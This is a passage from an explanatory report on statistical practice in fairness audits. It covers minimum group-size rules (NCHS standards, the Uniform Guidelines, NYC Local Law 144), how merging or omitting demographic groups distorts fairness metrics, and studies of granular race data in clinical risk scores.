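Some analysts set a minimum group size instead of judging each case. A popular rule is to merge every group with fewer than 30 records into "Other", on the grounds that the central limit theorem does not apply to smaller samples. Cut-offs can be far higher, such as the 500 examples that one benchmark for online comments requires.

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent records follows a normal distribution more and more closely as the number of records grows. The theorem has no threshold at 30 or anywhere else. How quickly the approximation becomes good depends on what the analyst is averaging, and for a rate it depends on how close the rate is to 0% or 100%. This is easy to check by calculating how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate:

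| Records | True rate | How often the interval contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 96% |
| 30 | 50% | 96% |
| 30 | 10% | 81% |
| 30 | 5% | 78% |

A group of 20 with a rate near 50% would go into "Other" even though the approximation works well for it, while a group of 30 with a false positive rate of 10% would stay separate with an interval that misses the true rate about one time in five.

An analyst can deal with a poor normal approximation by using a better interval, so it is not a reason to merge groups. With the same 30 records and a true rate of 10%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 97% of the time. But 30 records still give an imprecise estimate. If 15 of 30 people receive a decision, the Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67%. The central limit theorem does not cover interval width, but an interval that wide may be a good reason to merge the group.

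### The US health agency's standards for percentages

The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the main US health surveys, uses a minimum of 30 as only the first of several tests. Parker, Talih, Malec and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. The agency needed a rule it could apply automatically because its large reports contain too many percentages to examine individually and often have no room for confidence intervals.

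The agency first checks the denominator, the number of records behind the percentage, and withholds the figure if it is below 30. For most surveys, the effective sample size must also be at least 30. This is the number of records divided by a "design effect", which adjusts for the fact that interviewers often visit people in clusters and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

Next, the agency calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. These probabilities are exact for independent records, so the method does not need the normal approximation. The interval is usually a little wider than the Wilson interval. The agency then decides according to its width:

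| Width of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points or less | Publish |
| Between 5 and 30 points | Publish if the width is at most 130% of the percentage itself |
| 30 points or more | Withhold |

Some figures go to an official for review instead. These include rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which Parker and colleagues consider potentially important, and survey estimates whose standard errors are too uncertain.

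In practice, 30 records are often too few. If the rate is 15 out of 30, the interval runs from 31% to 69%, and the agency would withhold the rate. A rate near 50% needs close to 50 records to pass. A rate of 10% needs about 100, because the interval's width has to be small relative to the rate. For 10 out of 100, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, so its width is 127% of the rate, which is only just acceptable.

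A false positive rate can fail the relative test while its complement passes, even though both come from the same data. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5 of 50 healthy people. The confidence interval for this 10% false positive rate is 18.5 points wide, or 185% of the rate, so it fails. The tool correctly left the other 90% unflagged, and 18.5 points is only 21% of 90%, so that figure passes. Parker and colleagues address this problem by publishing the percentage that passes, with a footnote warning that its complement may be unreliable. An analyst who applied these standards to fairness metrics could therefore publish or withhold the same evidence depending on which rate they chose to report.

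The standards apply to each percentage separately, so a group can have a publishable selection rate and a true positive rate that is too uncertain to publish. Withholding only the uncertain rate is more useful than removing the group from every table. The agency requires a footnote wherever it withholds or flags a figure, and allows shorter reports to include an unreliable percentage if the analyst can justify it. Parker and colleagues suggest that combining subgroups or years may suit some reports better, even when the separate figures meet the standards.

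The National Center for Health Statistics still uses these standards. In *Health, United States*, its regular report on the nation's health, it prints an asterisk in place of any percentage that fails them. Its guidance for outside researchers, *Reliability of Estimates*, is less strict and presents the standards as one option analysts may consider. The National Center for Health Statistics (2023) has since added similar standards for rates (such as deaths per 100,000 people) and counts, which the 2017 standards did not cover.

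### The 2% rule in the Uniform Guidelines

US employment rules base their minimum on a group's share of a population instead of its number of records. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures explain how to judge whether a hiring test or other selection method disadvantages a racial group. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

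The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule (EEOC, 2024, section 4), a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants (a ratio of 85%), 48% of Hispanic applicants (80%) and 45% of American Indian applicants (75%), only the ratio for American Indian applicants suggests adverse impact.

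Section 15, EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), says that at least once a year employers should check every group that makes up at least 2% of the labour force in the area or 2% of the relevant workforce. The agencies' official commentary, EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, adds that for hiring they should also check groups that make up more than 2% of applicants. The commentary says employers must keep records on smaller groups too, but under Section 15, employers with 100 or fewer staff need records only for groups above 2% of the local labour force.

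A group can be 10% of the labour force and still supply only three applicants, so the 2% rule does not solve the problem of unreliable figures. The Guidelines address that problem separately. The commentary gives the example of an employer who hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 75%, which fails the four-fifths rule, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from numbers like these unless the difference persisted.

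When the numbers are too small to be reliable, section 4 allows the agencies to consider results from a longer period, or from similar employers using the same method. An analyst can then combine several years of data for one racial group, whereas a fairness researcher would often combine several racial groups from one year. Both approaches enlarge the sample, but only combining years keeps the result specific to the group. This assumes that the selection method and the applicants have not changed much over time.

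According to the commentary, the agencies do not rely mainly on significance tests because, in small samples, these tests usually fail to confirm even a large real difference. The four-fifths rule avoids this problem, but in a small group the ratio can easily fall below 80% by chance. The Guidelines keep the 1970s practice of combining Asians and Pacific Islanders.

The future of the Guidelines is in doubt. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights law on employment. In its view, unequal results should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its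 own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. Rescission by the EEOC would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines.

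### The 2% rule in New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. After public comments on an earlier draft of the rule, the city added a clause that lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023).

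An auditor who excludes a category under section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York* must justify the exclusion and still publish the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A reader can therefore calculate the missing impact ratio by dividing that rate by the highest selection rate in the table. The auditor must also state how many people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown.

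The city's own examples show that a group's percentage share is a poor measure of reliability. In the first, an audit compares 2,584 applicants by race, including 41 who are Native American or Alaska Native. When the audit divides applicants by both race and sex, only the 17 Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of them, giving a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if each of these women had the same 52% chance of selection as White men, a group of 17 would have a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

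The women are less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could omit their ratio, and then no ratio in the published tables would be below four-fifths. The city's example includes it. Both choices are statistically defensible, but they would give a casual reader very different impressions of the tool.

The second example has 168 applicants, including four men who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. These four are 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of them scored above the median, so the group ties with Hispanic men for the highest rate in the table. In a slightly different dataset, the audit could have compared every other group with these four men alone. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the clause would let the auditor leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

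The city's rule took effect in May 2023. It uses the same impact ratio as the federal Guidelines but does not depend on their remaining in force. However, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection based the audit's racial groups on those in the EEO-1, a form on which large companies report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may therefore have to define the groups itself.

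### Four rules applied to 41 applicants

The 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants in the city's first example are a useful test of all these rules. The tool selected 18 of them, or 44%, compared with 52% of White applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio for Native American and Alaska Native applicants is therefore 0.85.

| Rule | What it depends on | Result for the 41 applicants |
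|---|---|---|
| Merge groups with fewer than 30 records | Number of records | Keep the group separate |
| National Center for Health Statistics | Number of records and width of the interval | Withhold the selection rate |
| Uniform Guidelines | Share of the labour force, workforce or applicants | Check for adverse impact if the group is at least 2% of the local labour force |
| Local Law 144 | Share of the audit data | Publish the count and selection rate; the impact ratio is optional |

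The group easily passes the 30-record rule. It fails the health agency's standards because the Clopper–Pearson interval for its selection rate is 32 points wide, from 28% to 60%. Local Law 144 still requires the auditor to publish the selection rate, and makes only the ratio optional, because the group is 1.6% of the data. Whether the employer should check for adverse impact under the Guidelines depends on its location. It should do so in an area where Native Americans are 5% of the labour force, but the ratio of 0.85 would generally not count as evidence of adverse impact. Two fewer selections would have lowered the ratio to 0.75.

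Some of these results would change without any change in the evidence about the group. If 600 fewer people from other groups had applied, the 41 would be just over 2% of the data and the auditor would have to publish their impact ratio, even though the interval for their selection rate would be as wide as before. If only 20 of the 41 were qualified for the job, the health agency's standards would rule out a true positive rate at the first step, while an analyst who counted all 41 would still consider the group large enough.

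The minimum-size rules would all keep a group like the Hispanic defendants in the COMPAS data. The group's 637 records make up 8.8% of the file, well above the 30-record minimum and the 2% share that New York uses. Its true positive rate, based on the 232 people recorded as reoffending, would be precise enough for the health agency to publish. Researchers who reduced the file to African-American and Caucasian defendants left this group out.

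## What merging does to a fairness metric

Of the COMPAS studies that Simson and colleagues could reconstruct, 20 merged racial groups instead of omitting them. The effect of merging on a rate follows from arithmetic, so an analyst can work out most of it before seeing any results.

### The weighted average

Suppose a tool flags x₁ of the n₁ people in one group and x₂ of the n₂ people in another, so that the rates are r₁ = x₁/n₁ and r₂ = x₂/n₂. In the merged group, the tool has flagged x₁ + x₂ of n₁ + n₂ people. Since x₁ = n₁r₁ and x₂ = n₂r₂:

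merged rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The merged rate is therefore the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their denominators. The same holds for any number of groups. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) likewise states that a population's confusion table is the average of its groups' tables, weighted by each group's share of the population.

If the analyst merges groups B and C in the invented screening example, their combined true positive rate is (196 + 3)/(280 + 5), or 69.8%. This is only 0.2 points below group B's own rate of 70%, because group C, with a rate of 60%, supplies just five of the 285 ill people. The merger reduces the max–min gap from 20 points to 10.2.

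Each group's weight in a merged rate is its share of that rate's denominator, so the weights differ between metrics. Suppose a merged category contains 100 people from group D, of whom 80 are ill, and 100 from group E, of whom 20 are ill. Group D has 80% of the weight in the true positive rate but only 20% in the false positive rate. The true positive rate therefore mostly describes group D and the false positive rate mostly describes group E, though a reader would naturally take both to describe the same 200 people.

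### Why merging cannot widen the gap

A merged group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the groups in it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Merging can therefore shrink the max–min gap but never widen it. This holds for both true and observed rates, although an observed gap usually shrinks partly because merging reduces sampling error. The equalized odds difference cannot grow either, whether the analyst takes the larger of the two gaps or their average.

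Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, prove the equivalent result for ratios of rates. They illustrate it with admissions to an imaginary university, using figures adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
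| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

Across the four separate groups, admission rates differ by up to 24.4 points, and the highest rejection rate is 4.5 times the lowest. Merging the genders reduces the gap to 16.2 points and the ratio to 2.4, while merging the races reduces them to 4.6 points and 1.3.

Merging can still reverse the direction of a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The university admits gender A more often than gender B within each race, but less often overall, because three-quarters of gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that gender A was at a disadvantage.

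A small gap between separate groups therefore guarantees a small gap after merging, but the separate groups can still differ widely when the gap after merging is small. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups that combine several characteristics, such as race and gender.

### Opposite disparities cancel

Suppose a lender approves 20% of applicants from the majority, 14 of 40 (35%) from one small group and 2 of 40 (5%) from another. The max–min gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points. If the analyst merges the two small groups, their combined approval rate is 16 of 80, or 20%, and the gap falls to zero.

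Forty records per group would have been enough to show that both groups' rates differ from the majority's 20%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 22% to 50% for the first group and 1% to 17% for the second, and neither contains 20%. The merged interval, 13% to 30%, does contain it. Merging gives a narrower interval than the first group has alone, but the merged rate doesn't describe either group.

Differences cancel exactly only when the rates and group sizes happen to balance, but they cancel partially whenever one group in the merged category has a rate above the majority's and another has a rate below it. Researchers call a related problem "fairness gerrymandering". *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which men and women receive positive decisions at the same average rate, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned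 women receive them less often than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women.

### A larger group dilutes a disparity

Now suppose the disparity affects only one small group. The lender approves 2 of its 40 members (5%), and the analyst merges it with 360 people whom the lender approves at the majority's rate of 20% (72 people). The merged rate is 74 of 400, or 18.5%, so merging shrinks the measured gap with the majority from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

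Adding any number of unaffected people to an affected group makes the harm harder to detect, even though the sample is larger. If the lender treated the 40 like the majority, their rate would have a standard error of 6.3 points, so the gap of 15 points is 2.4 standard errors. The merged group's standard error is 2 points, so its gap of 1.5 points is only 0.75 standard errors. In general, if the affected group makes up a share w of the merged category, merging multiplies the gap by w but the standard error only by √w, so the gap measured in standard errors is multiplied by √w, here about 0.32.

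Weighting each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's size, as in the earlier clustering example, has a similar effect without merging any groups. Foulds and colleagues object to such weights. In their example, majority members have an 80% chance of the good outcome and minority members have a 10% chance. The weighted measure is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and 0.007 if it is 1%, although the minority fares equally badly in both cases.

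### An unaffected group appears harmed

The merged rate can also mislead readers about the people who were not affected. Suppose the lender approves 20% of the majority, 5 of 100 people (5%) in one small group, and 12 of 60 (20%) in another. The merged rate for the two small groups is 17 of 160, or 10.6%, so a report would state that the lender approves the combined category about half as often as the majority. That understates the gap for the first group, which the lender approves a quarter as often as the majority, and wrongly implies a gap for the second.

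If the lender responds to the merged result by relaxing its rule for the whole category until the merged rate reaches 20%, and approvals rise by 9.4 points in both groups, the first group's rate becomes 14.4% and the second's 29.4%. The measured gap between the merged category and the majority falls to zero, but the max–min gap between the separate groups is still 15 points, and the first group is still below the majority.

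### The choice of reference group

Analysts often merge the groups they are not studying into one comparison group, as in "White against non-White" or "Black against everyone else." The table shows how much difference this makes for an invented moderation tool. It counts only acceptable posts, so the last column is the false positive rate.

| Group | Acceptable posts | Wrongly deleted | False positive rate |
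|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Black | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Asian | 200 | 10 | 5% |

All of the following comparisons come from these 2,000 posts:

| Comparison | Rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest group | 20% and 5% | 15 points |
| Black against White | 20% and 10% | 10 points |
| Black against everyone else | 20% and 11.9% | 8.1 points |
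| Non-White against White | 17% and 10% | 7 points |
| Black against all users | 20% and 13.5% | 6.5 points |

The non-White rate hides that the tool treats Asian users better than White users. Comparing Black users with everyone else makes the Black rate look less unusual, because "everyone else" includes Hispanic users, whom the tool treats just as badly. Comparing Black users with all users shrinks the difference further, because the overall rate includes Black users themselves.

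A merged reference group also makes the result depend on who uses the platform. Suppose the false positive rates stay the same but White users wrote 200 of the posts and Hispanic users 1,200. The difference between Black users and everyone else falls from 8.1 points to 3.1, while the difference between Black and White users remains 10 points. Two studies that both compare "Black and non-Black" users can therefore produce different results for the same tool.

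In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) trained models on a national survey of American students to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. They compared each racial group with all the others, and then compared a "privileged" category (White and Asian students) with an "unprivileged" one (Black, Hispanic and multiracial students). Among students who earned a degree, one model wrongly predicted failure for 6% of Asian, 12% of White, 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students. The privileged category's rate must lie between 6% and 12%, so it overstates the rate for Asian students and understates it for White students. On predicted graduation rates, all the models put Black students at a greater disadvantage than Hispanic students, a difference the merged comparison could not show.

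### AUC can leave the members' range

Many studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a tool's scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen actual positive scores higher than a randomly chosen actual negative, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

Merging two groups adds pairs whose members come from different groups, which neither group's own AUC includes. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) write the merged AUC as a weighted average over every combination of groups. Two groups give four terms: one for the pairs inside each group, one for positives from the first group against negatives from the second, and one for the reverse. Averaging the groups' own AUCs leaves out the last two terms, as Sudjianto and Liu (2025) point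 out in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. In their example of six records in two groups, these terms account for five of the nine pairs. The groups' own AUCs are 1 and 0.5, and the merged AUC is 0.89.

The merged value can also fall outside the range of the members' values, unlike in that example. Groups D and E again have 100 people each, with 80 ill in D and 20 ill in E. Suppose a tool gives everyone in D a high score and everyone in E a low one. All the scores within each group are tied, so each group's AUC is 0.5. After merging, 64% of the pairs of one ill and one healthy person consist of an ill person from D and a healthy person from E, which the tool ranks correctly. Another 32% are ties within a group and count as half, so the merged AUC is 0.80. If the majority's AUC were also 0.80, a comparison with the merged category would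 show no disparity, although the tool cannot tell ill from healthy people in either small group. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) has a similar example from mapping, with an AUC of 0.67 for a whole region and 0.48 and 0.51 for its two parts.

The merged value can also be lower than either group's own value. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks perfectly inside every group but gives everyone in one group a higher score than anyone in the next. If half the records in each group are positive, the merged AUC is ½ + ½Σq², where q is each group's share of the records. Each group's own AUC is 1, but the merged AUC is 0.75 for two equal groups and 0.67 for three.

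Merging can change which of two tools has the higher AUC, because the merged AUC also depends on pairs between groups. A tool that has the higher true positive rate in every member group also has the higher rate in the merged group, since both tools' rates are averaged with the same weights. This doesn't always hold for AUC. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating when a language model's answer is wrong, using four sets of questions as the groups. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC in all four groups but the lower AUC for some mixture of them.

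Comparing people from different groups can reveal unfairness that separate AUCs miss. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on COMPAS data and found an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White ones, which slightly favours Black defendants. But when the model compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a White defendant who did, it correctly ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, it was right 81.3% of the time. A single merged AUC averages all four figures and hides this difference. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) avoids the problem by reporting the comparisons between each group and everyone else separately from the group's own AUC.

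Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, because it averages two rates that weight the groups differently when they are merged. If the useless tool flags everyone in D and no one in E, its balanced accuracy is 50% in each group and 80% in the merged one. The Brier score (the average squared error of predicted probabilities) and log loss are simple averages over records, as Sudjianto and Liu note, so their merged values stay between the values for the separate groups.

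### When merging gives a better estimate

Merging groups reduces random error. An analyst can estimate a small group's true rate from the group's own observed rate, which is right on average but noisy, or from the merged rate, which varies less but is biased if the groups' true rates differ. A standard way to compare the two estimates is by expected squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

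Let the small group have n records, let the rest of the merged category have m, and let d be the true difference between their rates. If each record has roughly the same variance v = p(1 − p), the expected squared errors are:

separate: v/n

merged: (m/(n + m))² × d² + v/(n + m)

The first term of the merged error is the squared bias, since the rest of the category supplies m of the n + m records and pulls the estimate that far towards its own rate. Setting the merged error below the separate one and rearranging gives:

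d² < v/n + v/m

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two observed rates. Merging therefore improves the estimate only if the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the observed difference. The same condition follows from the formulas in *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026), which studies the general problem of combining a noisy, unbiased estimate with a precise one that may be biased.

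When a group of 40 people is merged with a group of 160 and both rates are near 20%, v is 0.16 and the break-even difference is √(0.16/40 + 0.16/160), or 7.1 points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in the estimate for the group of 40. In the last column, the analyst merges the groups only if a test finds no significant difference between their rates at the 5% level.

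| True difference | Separate | Merged | Merged unless a test finds a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 7.1 points | 6.3 points | 6.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 14.1 points | 6.3 points | 11.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 21.2 points | 6.3 points | 17.2 points | 8.4 points |

Merging cuts the error by more than half if the groups are alike, but nearly doubles it if they differ by 14 points. Most of the added error affects the small group. For the larger group of 160, merging in that case raises the typical error only from 3.2 points to 4.0.

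Merging with a larger group is not safer. Even if the rest of the merged category had an unlimited number of people, the break-even would still be 6.3 points, the standard error of the small group's own rate. The bias would also be larger, because the small group would have almost no weight in the merged rate. Merging with another group of 40 raises the break-even to 8.9 points but reduces the standard error only to 4.5 points.

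An analyst can rarely tell from the data which side of the break-even they are on. The break-even is one standard error of the difference, and a test at the 5% level detects a true difference of that size only 17% of the time. The true difference would have to be about 20 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. If it is between 7 and 20 points, merging makes the estimate worse, and the test will often miss the difference. Comparing the observed difference with the break-even is no more reliable, because the observed difference will exceed 7.1 points about a third of the time even if the groups are identical. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) explain that the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the small group's rate, because the observed difference contains the random error of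 both estimates. An analyst with enough data to measure the difference well would have little need to merge.

This is also why testing first works poorly at moderate differences, as Lin and colleagues note. The test often misses a difference large enough to make merging harmful, and the analyst then merges. More sophisticated ways of combining the estimates can limit the worst losses, but Oberst and colleagues show that no method beats the separate estimate at every possible difference. The decision has to rest partly on outside knowledge, such as larger studies in which the two groups had similar rates. Without such knowledge, a nonsignificant difference is a weak reason to merge.

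### What omission does to the gap

Omitting a group from the results does not change any other group's rate. In the example where 12 of 60 people received loans, the same rate as the majority, omitting the harmed group would not make those 60 look harmed too. The overall rate and the rate for "everyone else" do change, because both included the omitted group. If the analyst deletes the group's records before training a model, the model and everyone's rates may also change.

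Omitting a group, like merging groups, can only shrink the max–min gap or leave it the same, though for a different reason. The gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Omitting a group between them changes nothing, while omitting one of those two means the gap is calculated using the next-highest or next-lowest rate instead. When the lender approved 5% of a group of 40 and 20% of everyone else, merging left a gap of 1.5 points. Omitting the 40 leaves no gap, and the remaining figures don't show that the group had a lower approval rate.

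Very small groups often have the highest or lowest rates, partly because their rates are so noisy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a model on the COMPAS data with an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the largest possible value, between the most and least favoured groups. Without the groups that had fewer than 30 test records, which together contained eight of the 1,235 people in the test data, the difference was 0.296. The original value is only weak evidence of how the model treats people like those eight, but the lower value provides none because it leaves them out.

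An omission rule can also cause different metrics to cover different groups. Zhang and Chu included a group's selection rate if it had at least 100 test records, but included its error rates only if it also had at least 30 actual positives and 30 actual negatives. This is sensible because each error rate is calculated from only the actual positives or only the actual negatives. However, a group of 500 with 20 actual positives can then determine the selection gap but be left out of the equalized odds difference. An equalized odds difference smaller than the selection gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the tool's errors are more equal across groups than its decisions.

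## Experiments comparing merged and separate groups

A merged group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the groups in it, so it can hide differences between them. How much it hides depends on how much the groups differ, which several researchers have measured in datasets large enough to report every group both separately and merged.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used the records of 418,000 emergency department visits to a Boston hospital. Patients had reported their own race, and could choose a coarse category such as "Asian" or a granular one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers compared four coarse groups with the 26 granular groups inside them:

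| Coarse group | Patients | Granular groups | Smallest granular group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | 6 | Portuguese (586 patients) |
| Black | 32,000 | 4 | Caribbean (1,574) |
| Hispanic | 14,000 | 11 | Cuban (250) |
| Asian | 11,000 | 5 | Korean (500) |

Patients who gave only a coarse category count as a granular group of their own. They account for 92% of White visits and 39% of Asian visits.

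The three outcomes were admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge (3%). Movva and colleagues tested five risk scores. Two were established scoring rules, NEWS and CART, which doctors calculate from vital signs and age. The other three were logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which they trained on the hospital's data without using race.

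The experiments used four metrics: the false positive rate, the false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate), AUC, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The last summarises how precise the flags are at each true positive rate. A model that guesses at random scores 1 on it if everyone has the outcome and 0.03 if 3% do, so the metric depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

In the logistic regressions, at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group as a whole in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, metric and coarse group. There were such differences in all 12 combinations for the false positive rate and in six for AUC. Brazilian patients, whom the researchers counted as White in line with census guidelines, had a significantly worse precision–recall score than White patients overall for all three outcomes. Among Hispanic patients, the model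 predicted hospital admission less well for Mexican, Colombian and South American patients than for the whole category, and better for Salvadoran patients.

Movva and colleagues then compared the variation within coarse groups to the variation between them. For each metric, they calculated the standard deviation across the four coarse groups and the standard deviation across the granular groups within each coarse group, averaged over the four. The average within coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, in some cases more than twice as large. An audit using only the coarse groups would therefore have missed most of the variation by race.

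### Separating real differences from noise

To allow for chance differences among the 26 groups, Movva and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of patients to a training set and 70% to a test set, trained the models, calculated every group's metrics, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The models reached their best performance with only about 30% of the data, so the team could train on less than usual and keep more records for measuring the small groups. For each granular group, the team divided its average difference from the coarse group by the standard deviation of that difference across the 1,000 runs and converted the result to a p-value. They then applied a Bonferroni correction for 312 comparisons (26 groups, three outcomes and four metrics).

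This procedure probably understates the noise. Each test set contained 70% of the same pool of patients, so the test sets overlapped heavily. For a fixed model, a rate varies only about 55% as much between such test sets as between equally large sets of new patients, which makes the p-values too small. Some of the 34 significant results might not be significant under a stricter test, but the main finding does not depend on them. For NEWS and CART, which need no training, the researchers used an ordinary bootstrap, which does not have this fault. At least one granular group still differed significantly in 22 of 48 combinations for NEWS and 32 of 48 for CART.

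The comparison of spreads is less reliable because noise widens the spread between small groups. Movva and colleagues checked this by cutting each coarse group to about 15% of its size, to make the average coarse group as large as the average granular one. The same nine pairs still had the larger spread inside coarse groups. But the average granular group has about 7,000 patients only because one of them, White patients who gave no further detail, has 117,000. More than half have fewer than 1,000, so their estimates were still noisier than those for the reduced coarse groups.

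The problem is worst for return visits. If Cuban patients returned at the overall rate of 3%, a test set would contain only about 16 of their return visits, and the standard error of their false negative rate could be 12 percentage points. Subtracting the expected noise from the variance, as Lum and colleagues do, would have been a more direct check.

The comparison omits Native Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and the paper does not explain why. The counts for the 26 groups add up to about 390,000 visits, which leaves roughly 28,000 outside the comparison. Several of the "granular" groups, such as "Southeast Asian", "African" and "Other European", also combine many nationalities.

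### Why the models performed differently

Having few records was not the main cause. For hospital admission and for death or intensive care, none of the four metrics was significantly correlated with group size, though two were for return visits.

How often each group had the outcome mattered more. Across the 26 groups, outcome rates had rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.88 with the precision–recall score, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For example, Brazilian patients needed admission less often than White patients in general, and Movva and colleagues found that the model underpredicted their risk. It missed more of the Brazilian patients who needed admission and wrongly flagged fewer of those who didn't. Part of the variation in these three metrics therefore reflects differences in how ill the groups were. Outcome rates cannot explain all the variation, because AUC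 also varied, though less consistently, and it does not depend on the outcome rate in this way.

Rates of illness also differed between the groups. For example, Indian patients had a diagnosis of hypothyroidism almost three times as often as other Asian patients. Nurses give each arriving patient a severity score from 1 to 5, which should mean the same for everyone, but in three of the four coarse groups, its relationship with death or intensive care differed significantly between granular groups. Raising or lowering all the scores in a granular group by the same amount would not remove all the disparities, because it would not change the ranking of patients within the group, and therefore the group's AUC.

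The data come from one hospital, so they provide little evidence about, for example, Brazilian patients elsewhere. The practice that Movva and colleagues criticise continues. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, which covers one of the same prediction tasks, reports results only for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other" patients.

### Heart disease predictions in two Californian health systems

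Two later studies made a similar comparison for PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023 to predict a person's risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested the equations on 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California.

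Both studies used the C-index, a version of AUC for events that happen at different times. Au and colleagues also divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a value above 1 means the equations predicted too much disease.

| Group | C-index, Sutter | C-index, Kaiser | Predicted ÷ observed, Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79 | 0.764 | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | not separate | 0.757 | 0.86 |
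| Asian, merged | 0.83 | 0.773 | 1.18 |
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.806 | 1.29 |
| Filipino | 0.79 | 0.760 | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 0.757 | 1.23 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.748 | 1.39 |
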